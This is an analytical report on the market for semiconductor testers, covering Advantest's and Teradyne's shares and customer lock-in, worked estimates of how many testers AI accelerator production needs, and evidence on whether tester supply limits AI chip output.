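Wing VC argues that once a foundry and an OSAT have qualified a tester, the risk of replacement "approaches zero". Advantest's share of SoC tester sales rose from 56 per cent in 2024 to 66 per cent in 2025. This does not necessarily contradict lock-in, because a supplier can gain share without winning customers from a rival if its existing customers grow faster than the rival's.

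The value of sales helps to separate the two explanations. According to Investing.com's *Advantest raises FY26 guidance after strong Q2 results*, the SoC tester market was worth $4.1 billion in 2024. Multiplying each year's market by the shares gives:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole SoC tester market | $4.1 billion | $6.9 billion | 68% |
| Advantest | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion | 98% |
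| All other makers | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion | 30% |

Advantest took about four-fifths of the market's growth. Other makers' combined share fell by ten percentage points, but they still sold about $540 million more than the year before.

Growth among existing customers could explain the whole change. Suppose Advantest has 80 per cent of sales for AI and other computing chips and 40 per cent of sales for everything else, and no customer ever changes supplier. If computing chips account for 40 per cent of the market, Advantest's overall share is

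0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56 per cent.

If they account for 65 per cent, its share is

0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40 = 66 per cent.

With the market totals above, sales for computing chips would have risen from $1.6 billion to $4.5 billion while the rest stayed at about $2.4 billion. The 80 and 40 per cent are invented, but the resulting 2025 split is close to Teradyne's estimate. *泰瑞達 (TER) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Teradyne call transcript with a Chinese summary, gives that estimate as about $5 billion for computing chips and about $2 billion for mobile, car and industrial chips.

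Both companies' accounts fit this explanation. Smith said Teradyne was gaining share in most parts of the market but had its lowest share in the fastest-growing part. Advantest (2026) credited its gain to growing demand from key customers, new customer demand and factory capacity it had added in advance. It did not say how much each contributed, so some customers may also have switched suppliers. Even so, the 2025 figures are weak evidence that customers can switch easily.

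Most of Teradyne's more recent growth in computing also came from sources other than its new GPU customer. Its sales of testers for computing chips were roughly $500 million to $600 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly seven times those of a year earlier. In April the company expected only about $50 million from merchant GPUs in all of 2026, so the new customer can account for at most about a tenth of that quarter's computing sales.

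Teradyne's third-quarter revenue does not yet show a large effect from new approvals. Walen (2026), in *Teradyne (NASDAQ: TER) revenue jumps 70%*, reports semiconductor test revenue of $1.07 billion, including records in memory and in the segment that makes system-level test equipment. If both exceeded their second-quarter levels, SoC revenue was below about $800 million, compared with $843 million in the second quarter and $882 million in the first. This is weak evidence of whether the approvals will succeed, because Teradyne had already told investors that orders for computing chips would be concentrated in the first half of the year.

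The best evidence that customers change suppliers comes from memory chips. Smith said Teradyne entered the market for HBM speed testing after Advantest, but gained considerable share once it offered a machine with better performance and lower costs. Memory makers had working test programs for both suppliers' machines, so they could choose between them each time they bought more. In July 2026, Advantest warned that its memory share might fall that year and acknowledged that it had not fully captured the new test insertions created by faster memory chips. Growth in flash memory, where Advantest has traditionally been weaker, would also lower its share even if no customer left. The company expects to recover the lost share within a few years and says customers have committed to several of its coming products.

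SoC customers may become more like memory customers as they qualify second suppliers. For now, the evidence supports a limited form of lock-in, in which a chip already in production is likely to stay on the tester it started with, but its designer can choose a different tester for the next chip.

### Why a new chip design gives a second supplier its chance

Factories buy most of their testers for a chip while its output is rising. Suppose output rises for 12 months and then levels off, and approving a second tester also takes 12 months. If approval starts when production does, it finishes just as the factory stops adding machines. Starting a year earlier would let the second supplier compete for every order.

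Teradyne therefore looks for chips early in their life cycle. After its first approval at a GPU company, it planned to convert more chips to its testers. Those chips could enter production in late 2026, with larger orders following at the end of that year or in 2027. Smith said how quickly Teradyne could reach a GPU share of about 25 per cent would depend on how fast it converted these chips. He expects a customer with two suppliers eventually to give each between 30 and 70 per cent of its orders.

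Large designers sell many versions of each chip, and the established supplier has test programs for all of them. If demand for one version jumps, the factory can reassign its existing testers. The new supplier's testers can take the extra work only for versions whose test programs have been converted. The new supplier may still win urgent orders if it can deliver sooner, because chipmakers often delay ordering testers until they see wafers coming through the factory.

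Engineers who prepare two testers early may have to revise both programs. Advantest says customers often don't know how long a chip will take to test, or how many insertions it will need, until they have finished the design and measured the first chips.

The timing also means a buyer can miss its chance to add a supplier. Advantest said in its *Q3 FY2025 (Three months ended December 31st, 2025) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) that customers had launched many new custom chips in its 2025 financial year and would move them into volume production in the next. The designers of these chips have probably already chosen their testers, so their next chance to add a supplier at low cost will come with the following generation of chips.

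The most useful facts about a particular chipmaker are when its next design launches, whether it has converted its libraries for a second tester, and whether its OSATs have that tester installed. A chipmaker with a scheduled design, converted libraries and installed testers can shift its orders between suppliers within one chip generation. One starting from nothing will probably depend mainly on its present supplier for its next chip.

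### The alternatives to a single supplier

**Qualifying both suppliers** has made more progress than the other alternatives, mainly because of fear of shortages. Smith argues that even a supplier with plenty of total capacity may be unable to serve a particular customer on time, because it cannot predict when its customers' orders will coincide. In April 2026 an analyst reported that a maker of car and industrial chips had complained of a tester shortage. Smith replied that Teradyne was meeting its own customers' demand.

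The main obstacle is engineering work, because the customer needs a program and boards for both testers for every chip it wants to protect. Some customers hope to reduce this work by writing tests for a virtual tester and having software convert them for either supplier's machine. Smith calls this "tester agnostic development" and describes it as the final stage of the process. In April 2026 Teradyne bought TestInsight, whose development tools work with Teradyne's testers and competing ones. The purchase could make switching easier, but Advantest customers who use the tools now depend on Advantest's main competitor for them.

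**Moving work to system-level test** would reduce the time each chip spends on an ordinary tester. So far, manufacturers have mostly used it alongside testers rather than as a replacement. Wing VC notes that it takes longer per chip and needs more test chambers. It also comes after packaging, so it can't replace wafer sort, which happens before packaging.

It also does not necessarily take the buyer away from Advantest and Teradyne, since both sell the equipment, although Chroma offers another choice. Smith sees some advantage for customers in using one supplier from wafer sort to system-level test, because they can reuse work from one stage in the next. A buyer that did this would depend more on that supplier. He added that customers are skilled at choosing the best machine for each stage, so they will not necessarily use one supplier throughout.

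**Building testers in-house** has a precedent in x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make for PCs and servers. An analyst on Teradyne's April call said companies had historically tested more of these chips on their own equipment. The approach suits a company that owns its factories and makes similar chips in very large numbers for many years. A designer such as Nvidia would have to persuade its foundry and OSATs to install and maintain a machine they could not use for other clients.

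Wing VC says Nvidia and TSMC would get too little return on their engineers' time from building their own testers, and that the idea "has been explicitly rejected". It does not say who rejected it or when, so the economic argument is more persuasive than the reported rejection. The trend in processors also seems to favour buying testers rather than building them. Smith expects the growing variety of data-centre CPUs to bring Teradyne new business, and Advantest says the V93000 already covers both x86 and ARM processors.

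New entrants have so far found more opportunities in testers for less demanding chips. StatementDog's summary of Teradyne's July call lists Chinese competitors as a risk in car and industrial testing. Wing VC says Chinese makers are generations behind in testers for the most advanced SoCs. An entrant in that market would need a machine with enough power and speed, libraries for customers' existing tests, engineers at the main packaging sites, and a chip designer willing to spend about a year on a supplier with no record in volume production.

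The market has become more attractive since the smaller companies merged. Test equipment's share of the industry's capital spending has doubled since 2023, to about 8 per cent in the first five months of 2026. But this growth has not produced a new leader, even in silicon photonics, where chips communicate by light and no supplier had a long-established position. Teradyne estimates that the market for testing these chips is about $100 million in 2026 and thinks it and its main competitor have roughly equal shares. Specialists have entered as partners. For example, ficonTEC, a Chinese-owned German company, supplies equipment for aligning the optical parts and works with Teradyne. Some governments may want to support another supplier, but it would still have to complete the same approvals for each chip.

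## Calculating how many testers AI chip production needs

A chipmaker that cannot buy more testers loses output only if it needs them, so an analyst has to estimate how many machines a given number of accelerators requires. For one test insertion, the estimate is:

testers needed = units per year × test hours per unit × (1 + retest rate) ÷ (units tested in parallel × productive hours per tester per year)

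Multiplying units by test hours gives the testing hours a year's production requires. The retest rate raises this total because factories test some chips again, for example when a dirty contact may have made a good chip fail. Parallel testing reduces the number of machines needed, since a tester that handles two chips at once tests twice as many per hour. Productive hours exclude repairs, board changes, engineers' work on new test programs and waiting for chips.

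This example assumes that 10 million packages a year go through final test for 20 minutes each, with one package at a time on each tester and no retests. A tester in use for 80 per cent of the 8,760 hours in a year has 7,008 productive hours. At three packages an hour, it tests about 21,000 a year, so 10 million packages need 476 testers.

Ten million is a round number chosen for illustration. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, cites an estimate by the investment bank KeyBanc that Nvidia would make 1.5 million Rubin GPUs in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of 2 million. Final test of those 1.5 million GPUs, at 20 minutes each, would need only 72 testers. Analysts should check whether such forecasts count packages or dies, because a Rubin package has two processor dies.

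Doubling the test time doubles the number of testers, and testing twice as many packages at once halves it. For 10 million packages and 80 per cent use, final test needs:

| Minutes per package | One at a time | Two at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 238 | 119 | 60 |
| 20 | 476 | 238 | 119 |
| 60 | 1,427 | 714 | 357 |

If the testers work 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, the 476 becomes 635.

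### Adding wafer sort and other insertions

The analyst applies the formula to each insertion and adds the results. The number of units can differ between insertions. For example, if each package contains two processor dies, 10 million packages need 20 million good dies. If a third of dies fail wafer sort, the factory has to test 30 million dies to get that many.

The next table adds three tests: wafer sort, a test of the partly built module, and a short repeat of final test after burn-in. It assumes the factory tests units one at a time and retests 5 per cent of them. The times are invented, except for the 20 minutes for final test.

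| Insertion | Units tested | Minutes per unit | SoC testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer sort | 30 million dies | 5 | 375 |
| Module test | 10 million | 10 | 250 |
| Final test | 10 million | 20 | 500 |
| Repeat after burn-in | 10 million | 8 | 200 |
| Total | | | 1,325 |

The total is nearly three times the estimate for final test alone. It corresponds to about 56 minutes of tester time for each package.

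Wafer sort could take much longer than five minutes per die. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, says that testing one wafer can take many minutes or even a day. On a wafer with 80 processor dies, a day works out to 18 minutes per die. Wafer sort would then need 1,349 testers, and the total would rise to about 2,300.

HBM needs a separate calculation because memory makers test it mostly on memory testers. Ten million packages with eight stacks each contain 80 million stacks. Each minute of test time per stack requires about 190 memory testers if each machine tests one stack at a time, and proportionally fewer if it tests several at once. Wing VC estimates that HBM3E, the generation used with Blackwell, takes about twice as long to test as the older HBM2E.

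### How reliable the test times are

The 20-minute figure comes from the investor Wing VC, which named no source for it. Wing VC wrote that a Blackwell-class accelerator can spend "well over 20 minutes" on equipment that tests a phone chip in 30 to 60 seconds. It applies the figure to a whole accelerator in one place and to a single die in another. If each die takes 20 minutes, a package with two dies needs at least 40.

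The evidence for how much test times have grown is somewhat better. Doug Lefever, Advantest's chief executive, said Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, according to the *Financial Times*, cited in Shilov's *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper*. Lefever is well placed to know, although Advantest benefits when customers expect longer tests.

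Sean cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that final test takes about seven times as long for Rubin as for Hopper. *輝達大單吃不完* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site SETN, also reports much longer test times for Rubin but gives no figure.

Together, these estimates give a rough final test time for Rubin. If Blackwell takes 20 minutes, Hopper takes 5 to 6.7 minutes and Rubin takes 35 to 47 minutes. At KeyBanc's figure of 1.5 million Rubin GPUs, final test would then need 125 to 167 testers.

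However, the estimates may not measure the same thing. Lefever's ratio seems to cover every test from wafer to shipment, since Shilov attributes the increase to dozens of tests on different tools. Nomura's covers only final test. Before relying on the sevenfold figure, an analyst should check Nomura's own report to see how it defines final test and whether it measured the time or forecast it.

An estimate that includes burn-in would overstate how many testers are needed, because most burn-in takes place on other equipment. Taiwan's *Money Weekly*, for example, lists long burn-in as one reason AI chips keep the test company KYEC busy.

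### Why test time grows

Testers check much of a chip's logic by a method called scan. The tester shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into chains of storage cells inside the chip, lets the logic run briefly, and shifts the result out. The time this takes is roughly:

scan time = number of patterns × cells per chain ÷ shifts per second

With 20,000 patterns, 10,000 cells per chain and 100 million shifts a second, one run takes two seconds. A chip with twice as many cells takes twice as long unless its designers divide the cells into more chains, and it usually also needs more patterns. Engineers also repeat many tests at different voltages and temperatures.

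Hopper has 80 billion transistors and Blackwell has 208 billion. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts Rubin at 336 billion, 4.2 times as many as Hopper, so transistor count alone does not explain Nomura's sevenfold increase. Shilov describes test complexity as growing almost exponentially with the number of transistors. These figures suggest much slower growth, though still faster than the growth in transistors.

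Some of the extra time comes from testing more parts and the links between them. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E, so eight stacks have 16,384 connections instead of 8,192. Chips also go through more types of test. Israni lists only wafer probing and final test for high-performance chips in 2000, but adds system-level test, production burn-in and tests of optical parts by 2026.

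Scan tests heat a chip by making many of its cells switch at once. Engineers can keep the temperature down by shifting the test patterns more slowly or by testing part of the chip at a time, but both make the test longer. Vineet Pancholi of Amkor told Semiconductor Engineering that a hot spot on one die can affect the performance of a neighboring die, and that manufacturers use test patterns that switch on only some cores. The problem grows with each generation. Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts, compared with 1,200 for its predecessor, and its memory stacks have 12 layers instead of eight, according to Lockwood. Teradyne says a partly built module on its wafer can draw thousands of watts during a test.

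Manufacturers accept the longer tests because a missed fault has become more expensive. TechInsights illustrates this by contrasting the graphics cards Nvidia used to sell to consumers with the racks it now sells to data centres. Wing VC estimates that the cost of testing has risen from less than 2 per cent of a chip's price to between 5 and 7 per cent for the most complex AI packages.

### Comparing the result with tester production

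Advantest can build more than 5,000 SoC testers a year, according to Sean. That is over ten times the 476 testers in the simple example and almost four times the 1,325 in the fuller one, without counting Teradyne's machines.

The real gap is wider, because factories keep testers for years and buy new ones only to expand or replace old ones. Under the fuller example's assumptions, factories would need about 530 more testers if accelerator production rose from 6 million to 10 million packages and test times stayed the same. An additional 10 million accelerators would occupy 5,000 new testers only if each accelerator needed 3.5 hours of tester time.

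Other chips, including CPUs and networking chips, account for part of the gap. Advantest says CPUs need about as much wafer sort as accelerators, or slightly more, but less final test. Chips with short tests can also occupy many machines if factories make enough of them. A billion phone chips at 45 seconds each would need about 1,780 testers if factories tested them one at a time, or about 450 if they tested four at once.

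Accelerators would also need more testers under less favourable assumptions. In the fuller example, doubling every test time, lowering use to 60 per cent and raising the retest rate to 10 per cent gives about 3,700 testers for the same 10 million packages. Manufacturers rarely publish their retest rates or how many hours their testers run, so outsiders cannot easily tell which assumptions are more accurate.

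Testers may work less than 80 per cent of the time, because test companies have to install machines before a new chip arrives, and the chip may be late. *Money Weekly* reported in September 2026 that changes to Rubin's cooling had delayed its first tests at KYEC to the end of the third quarter. In November, SETN's *LEAP明年翻倍、Rubin測試* cited analysts who said HBM supply was limiting the number of Rubin chips to test and had delayed full production to the first quarter of 2027. Testers set up for Rubin would have stood idle in the meantime unless KYEC could use them for other chips.

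Some spare capacity is deliberate. Nvidia agreed to pay KYEC in advance to build test capacity and reserve it for Nvidia, according to *輝達預付款鎖定測試產能*, an October 2026 article on SETN. This protects Nvidia against a sudden rise in demand, but KYEC may not be able to offer those machines to other clients when Nvidia has no chips to test. Factories also need enough testers for their busiest month. If output in that month is 50 per cent above average, they need 50 per cent more machines than the yearly average implies.

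Advantest may also sell fewer machines than it can build. The investment firm Bernstein forecast that the company would ship 2,000 testers from its EXA Scale line, the current V93000 generation, in 2026, according to AllMind's *Advantest stock gains on upgrade*. Sean reports that Advantest forecasts SoC tester sales of 1,375 billion yen in the year to March 2027. At 150 yen to the dollar, the average price would be about $1.8 million if Advantest sold 5,000 machines and about $4.6 million if it sold 2,000. The two forecasts cover different periods, and Bernstein's includes only one product line. A reliable average price would show roughly how many testers Advantest sells.

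A count of machines also doesn't reflect differences in what each can do. Advantest says 10,000 testers in today's configuration would be equivalent to about 20,000 in its 2020 configuration.

The published figures therefore show that final test of accelerators, at 20 minutes each, cannot by itself account for Advantest's production capacity. They do not show how much of the rest is due to other chips, additional insertions or idle machines. Advantest says it is difficult to divide demand growth among GPUs, CPUs and custom chips because customers use many of them together.

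### Why testing before assembly pays

The yield of a whole package is the product of its parts' yields, as with the memory stacks alone. Tadayon, of Intel, gives this rule for stacked dies. A package with two processor dies and eight memory stacks has ten components. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that earlier tests missed, and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are good is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. About 9.6 per cent of packages therefore fail, before counting faults from assembly. With 20 components, as in Rubin Ultra, 18.2 per cent fail.

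If better tests cut the chance of a missed fault to 0.1 per cent, only about 1 per cent of ten-component packages would fail. At $30,000 per package, this would save about $2,570 for every package built, or $257 per component, so the better tests are worth paying for if they cost less than that. The true limit is a little lower because the manufacturer still loses each faulty component it finds.

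Repairing a stack after assembly is rarely practical. A working group for IEEE, the engineers' association, considers it technically possible but too expensive, and suggests including a spare die instead.

Testing earlier can reduce the total number of testers. To ship 10 million good packages, a manufacturer must build about 11.1 million if 9.6 per cent fail, but only 10.1 million if 1 per cent fail. In the fuller example, avoiding the extra packages would save up to about 127 SoC testers. Each extra minute of wafer sort would require about 75 more, so a small increase in test time could save at least as many testers as it required, provided that the memory makers improved their tests too.

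The savings from a test depend on which parts the manufacturer has already joined. The module test that Hurtarte recommends comes after the processors and memory are bonded, so finding a fault saves only the substrate and the cost of later steps. If those cost $1,000 and 5 per cent of modules are faulty, the test saves an average of $50 per module. Testing after the processors are attached but before the memory is added could save eight good memory stacks each time it finds a fault.

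Semiconductor Engineering's *How AI Is Changing Computing And Why Testing Is Critical* describes an industry move towards "known-good-everything", which means testing the dies, the interposer and the partly built module. However, Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Makes Testing More Complex* describes a trade-off between the cost of more test insertions and the cost of scrapping parts later, and concludes that no single balance suits every product.

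### Ways to need fewer testers

Testing several chips in parallel has the largest effect in the formula, but four sockets rarely make a tester four times as fast, because they have to share some instruments in turn. If each extra package adds 10 per cent to the test time, four packages take 1.3 times as long as one, and the tester is about 3.1 times as fast. Final test of 10 million packages at 20 minutes each would then need 155 testers instead of the ideal 119.

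Accelerators are especially hard to test in parallel. Testing four 1,000-watt packages at once takes 4,000 watts of power and as much cooling. Larger packages also need larger sockets, which leave less room on the test board (Semiconductor Engineering, *Test Distribution Evolves To Meet AI Challenges*). At wafer sort, probing several dies at once lowers the cost, but the boards may need more than 40 layers, which makes them harder to manufacture and less reliable (Senthilkumar, 2025, *HPC Test Challenges in the Era of Chiplet*).

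Yu (2026), in *Three new effective ways for AI Chip testing*, proposes machines that handle wafers or chip carriers in groups instead of one at a time, with smaller testers that need less factory space. Yu works for SEMICS, which makes test equipment, and many of the designs are still concepts. SEMICS says one part of the proposal, a liquid cooling system for compact testers, has run steadily at a heat load of 3,000 watts.

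In built-in self-test, circuits on the die generate the test patterns and check the results, so the tester has less data to send and receive. Siemens' *Tessent technologies to speed time-to-market for AI chips* describes self-test for memory blocks and a network that carries scan data around the chip. Such methods suit accelerators because accelerators contain many copies of the same core. For instance, a tester could send the same patterns to many of Blackwell Ultra's 160 main processing units at once. However, heat limits how many can run together, and the test circuits take up space on the die.

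Adaptive test changes the tests according to results from the same die or from earlier ones. IEEE's *Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap* (2023) describes programs that add or remove tests during production, pass data from one stage to the next and look for dies with unusual measurements. For example, a good die surrounded by bad ones might get a longer test. If 70 per cent of packages needed 15 minutes and the rest needed 25, the average would fall from 20 minutes to 18, and final test would need 429 testers instead of 476.

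Nvidia has chosen Advantest's adaptive system for high-volume production of Blackwell and later chips, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Advantest pioneers a new era of AI-powered semiconductor testing*. The system may reduce the number of testers Nvidia needs, but it could also make it harder to change suppliers, because Nvidia would have to replace the software along with the machines. The gains are also uncertain, since Semiconductor Engineering reports that growing complexity limits how well machine-learning models can use test data.

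Manufacturers can also move tests between stages. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Semiconductors Require An Integrated Test Solution* says exhaustive scan testing is becoming too expensive, so companies are running some functional tests earlier to concentrate later test time on the best parts. This can increase total tester time. In the example, moving one minute from final test to wafer sort removes 10 million minutes from final test but adds up to 30 million to wafer sort, because the factory tests three dies for every package. Stopping the test as soon as a die fails can recover some of that time.

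The simplest way to save time is to leave out tests, which Yu says manufacturers already do. They also replace some burn-in with a "virtual" version, at the risk of rejecting good chips. Leaving out tests can sharply increase the number of faulty dies that pass. In the example, 10 million of the 30 million dies at wafer sort are faulty. A test that catches 99.8 per cent of them misses 20,000, or about 0.1 per cent of the dies that pass. If a shorter test catches 98 per cent, it misses 200,000, or about 1 per cent. If the same change applied to all ten components in a package, the share of packages that fail would rise from about 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

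If final test and system-level test also miss a fault, the faulty package reaches the customer. At a rate of one such package in 1,000, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 100 faulty ones.

Engineers can measure part of this risk by giving the full test to a random sample of packages that passed the short one. If none of 3,000 packages fails, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the packages that pass the short test would fail the full one. At 20 minutes per package, testing the sample takes 1,000 hours, or about a seventh of one tester's productive year.

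## Judging whether testers are what limits AI chip output

Advantest can build almost four times as many SoC testers in a year as are needed to test 10 million accelerators in the fuller example. A lack of testers could still limit accelerator output if other chips take most of the machines, or if a new accelerator needs far more test time than its designer expected. Tester sales are not enough to identify a shortage, because they rise both when testers are scarce and when buyers add capacity well ahead of need. Factory records are better evidence, because unfinished goods collect in front of the slowest step.

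### What a test bottleneck would look like

If final test is the slowest step, finished packages wait for a free tester. Other shortages leave other goods waiting:

| What is scarce | What collects | Final-test machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Little, because later steps run short of work | Partly idle |
| HBM | Good processor dies without memory | Partly idle |
| Advanced packaging | Processor dies and memory stacks | Partly idle |
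| Final-test machines | Finished packages that nobody has tested | Fully used |
| Power at data centres | Tested accelerators and servers | Busy until buyers cut their orders |

A queue of untested packages suggests that testers are limiting output only if it keeps growing, or stays long, while the testers run every hour they can. A queue alone is weak evidence because a well-run factory keeps some packages in reserve so that its testers never run out of work. If packages are waiting while testers are idle, the factory probably lacks something else in the test cell, such as boards or handlers.

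OSATs rarely publish the length of their queues, so outsiders have to look for less direct signs.

| Sign of a bottleneck | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finished packages waiting for test | No clear public case in 2026 | Not observed |
| Longer delivery times for testers | Advantest, well over six months in July 2024; Teradyne, 12 to 16 weeks in April 2026 | Observed in 2024 |
| Rationed orders | Buyers pay in advance for testers and test capacity | Inferred |
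| Chip output rises when testers arrive | No clear public case | Not observed |

Delivery times depend on the number of orders and the speed of the factory:

delivery time in months = testers on order ÷ testers delivered per month

A maker that delivers 400 testers a month and has 1,200 on order needs three months to fill those orders. If the number on order doubles while deliveries stay the same, the wait grows to six months.

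In July 2024, the Taipei Times reported that Advantest's delivery times, normally three to four months, had stretched to far more than six because of demand linked to TSMC. Alex Wu of Advantest called the lead time "a critical issue" and hoped to shorten it a little by the end of the year. Chipmakers often order testers only once wafers are moving through the factory, so a delay that long could have left packaged chips waiting to be tested. But TSMC was also short of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2024, and it is unclear which shortage constrained output more.

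Teradyne's delivery time of 12 to 16 weeks in April 2026 is about what Advantest called normal two years earlier, so at least one of the two main suppliers was delivering on a normal schedule. There is no equally clear figure for Advantest's delivery times in 2026.

The evidence of rationing is indirect. Nvidia is paying KYEC in advance to reserve test capacity, and advance payments from Advantest's customers rose by 44.2 billion yen in the six months to September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高* (2026). Buyers may pay early to secure a place in a queue, but deposits also grow when orders do, and the increase equals only about 5 per cent of Advantest's sales in those six months. Neither case shows that a supplier refused or cut an order.

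If testers were the limit, accelerator output would rise soon after new ones arrived. Advantest shipped equipment and services worth 261.3 billion yen to Taiwan in July to September 2026, according to Sean. Yet in November, analysts cited by SETN still expected a shortage of HBM to hold back full production of Rubin until early 2027. This is only weak evidence that testers were not the limit, because OSATs need time to install them and many of the new machines may be for CPUs or custom chips.

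### How many testers the suppliers can build

Advantest has published a series of capacity figures for SoC testers:

| Date | SoC testers a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 1,000 | Production |
| July 2025 | 3,000 | Capacity |
| October 2026 | More than 5,000 | Capacity, as reported by Sean |
| March 2027 | At least 5,000 | Target, apparently met early |
| Late 2028 or early 2029 | 10,000 | Target, now due sooner |
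| No date | 15,000 or more | Possible next step, mentioned in July 2026 |
| No date | 20,000 | Under internal discussion in October 2026 |

Capacity tripled in about five years and then grew by at least two-thirds in the next 15 months. Mochizuki (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Advantest rushes to boost AI chip tester capacity to meet demand*, that chief executive Doug Lefever called the 5,000 target the "bare minimum" when the company set it. The 20,000 figure comes from Quartr's *Advantest Q2 2027 (Q&A) earnings summary* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the October results call, and is less certain than the targets Advantest has announced itself.

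Advantest (2026) said in April that its capacity targets and their timing include buffers and "do not directly equate" to sales, and that it would speed up or hold back depending on demand and parts supply. A maker with capacity for 5,000 testers may therefore deliver far fewer. Machine counts also leave out upgrades. Advantest sells additional modules for testers that customers already own, so a factory can add some test capacity without a new machine.

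Delivered sales are firmer evidence, and they rose quickly. Advantest sold SoC testers worth 353.3 billion yen in July to September 2026, about 49 per cent more than in January to March. Its memory tester sales rose from 36.8 billion to 53.4 billion yen between the same two quarters.

A weaker yen makes Advantest's sales growth look larger than it was. Its *Consolidated Financial Results of FY2026 Q2 (Semi-Annual)* (2026) reports sales of 845.2 billion yen for the six months to September, up 60.5 per cent from a year earlier. The average exchange rate moved from 146 to 160 yen to the dollar between the two periods. At those rates, sales rose from about $3.6 billion to $5.3 billion, or 46 per cent.

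Advantest expects to deliver still more from October 2026 to March 2027. Its October forecast implies sales of about 1,018 billion yen for those six months, at an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, which is about 28 per cent more in dollars than in the previous six months. According to Quartr, SoC tester shipments should rise in October to December and again in the following quarter, helped by the faster expansion of capacity.

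The main evidence for Teradyne is its revenue and delivery times. Futurum Group's *Teradyne Q2 FY 2026 Doubles Semiconductor Test Revenue* reports semiconductor test revenue of $1.12 billion in the second quarter, up 128 per cent from a year earlier. Because these sales more than doubled, Teradyne was not close to a fixed limit at the start of that year. This revenue slipped to $1.07 billion in the third quarter, according to the results Teradyne reported in October.

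The fall came in the same three months that Advantest's total sales rose by 30 per cent. If buyers were taking every SoC tester they could get, Teradyne would have sold as many as it could build. A parts shortage might have limited its output, and it had warned investors to expect uneven orders from computing customers. Still, the figures fit a shortage of Advantest machines better than a general shortage of testers. Advantest machines can be scarce even when Teradyne has testers to spare, because a designer that has approved only Advantest's V93000 cannot use a Teradyne tester instead.

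The supply of memory testers looks tighter. Futurum Group says Teradyne's book-to-bill ratio in memory, the value of new orders divided by the value of deliveries, was above two. On memory revenue of $212 million, Teradyne therefore received more than $424 million of orders, and its backlog grew by more than $212 million. At that quarter's rate of delivery, the additional backlog would take at least another three months to clear. Some customers may have asked for later delivery, in which case the ratio overstates the delay.

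SEMI forecast in August that worldwide sales of test equipment would rise by 31 per cent in 2026 to $15.3 billion, and reach $20.8 billion by 2028. The 2026 figure implies sales of about $11.7 billion in 2025, so they would grow by 78 per cent in three years. SEMI expects sales of all chipmaking equipment to grow by about 70 per cent over the same period, from $135 billion to nearly $230 billion. After a sharp rise in 2026, test equipment sales would roughly keep pace with the rest of the industry.

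The forecast may already be too low. Advantest now expects its sales to grow by 65 per cent in the year to March 2027. In April, it estimated the whole SoC tester market at $8.7 billion to $9.5 billion for calendar 2026. By October, it was forecasting SoC tester sales of 1,375 billion yen, or about $9 billion, for itself alone that financial year. Advantest therefore expects to sell about as much as it had forecast for the entire market, although its financial year starts three months after the calendar year.

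### What slows expansion

A contract manufacturer builds Advantest's SoC testers, so expanding output depends partly on how quickly that partner can start up its second factory. Advantest makes more of its memory testers in-house, and it told investors in July that this makes memory tester production harder to expand.

Short forecasts used to be another obstacle. In the July question-and-answer session, Advantest said customers had rarely given it more than six months' notice of what they would need, which was too little to persuade its suppliers to expand. Suppose some parts take nine months to arrive and building the tester takes another two. A tester maker with six months' notice would have to buy parts for machines that no customer had yet asked for. Close customers now give 18 months' notice, so the tester maker could wait for their forecasts and still deliver on time.

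Longer forecasts help only if they are accurate, and recent ones have missed by a wide margin. Advantest's *FY2025 Q2 (Three months ended September 30, 2025) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2025) predicted a softer final quarter of 2025 while customers switched to new chips. Three months later, Advantest reported that customers had brought orders forward because their chips were reaching volume production sooner than planned. Sales for that quarter rose 25.5 per cent from a year earlier, according to Mochizuki.

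Advantest's forecast for the year to March 2027 rose from 1,420 billion yen in April to 1,714 billion in July and 1,863 billion in October. Even allowing for the weaker yen, the October figure is more than a quarter higher than April's. Underestimating demand by that much could have created a long queue for testers. But Advantest expects to deliver the extra machines within the same financial year, so its buffers and expansion seem to have met most of the unplanned demand.

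Parts may be harder to obtain than factory space. Testers contain a lot of DRAM, and in October the company said demand for memory and other key parts still exceeded supply. AI data centres are a large cause of this shortage. Tester makers need memory from manufacturers that themselves need testers to produce more of it.

The problem extends to other chips. Wang (2026), in *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch*, cites the trade publication *The Elec* on severe shortages and sharply longer delivery times for several components, including CPUs, GPUs, driver chips and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after purchase. A missing chip can hold up a whole machine. If a maker has FPGAs for 4,000 testers and enough of everything else for 5,000, it can finish only 4,000.

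So far, the shortages have slowed the two main suppliers less than this might suggest. After Wang's report appeared in June, Advantest raised its sales forecast in July and again in October. Large tester makers have long-term agreements with suppliers, and a company that sells a machine for millions of dollars can usually pay more for memory than a phone maker can. Smaller tester makers may be worse off. Advantest's inventories grew from 231.7 billion yen in March to 352.4 billion in September, which could mean that it was stocking up on scarce parts or that unfinished testers were waiting for the last few components.

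New testers also need people to run them. In SEMI's survey of Taiwanese chip, test and measurement companies, every respondent reported some shortage of skilled staff, and more than 60 per cent ranked it first among four major challenges. The companies were asking the government to pay for training, so they had reason to stress the problem. Still, an OSAT without enough engineers to write and correct test programs would gain little from getting its testers sooner.

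### Evidence that tester supply is the limit

Sean makes the most direct case, arguing that building testers is "the step that binds". He says Advantest raised its October forecast because it could build and ship more machines than planned. If so, customers must have wanted more testers than Advantest had planned to supply.

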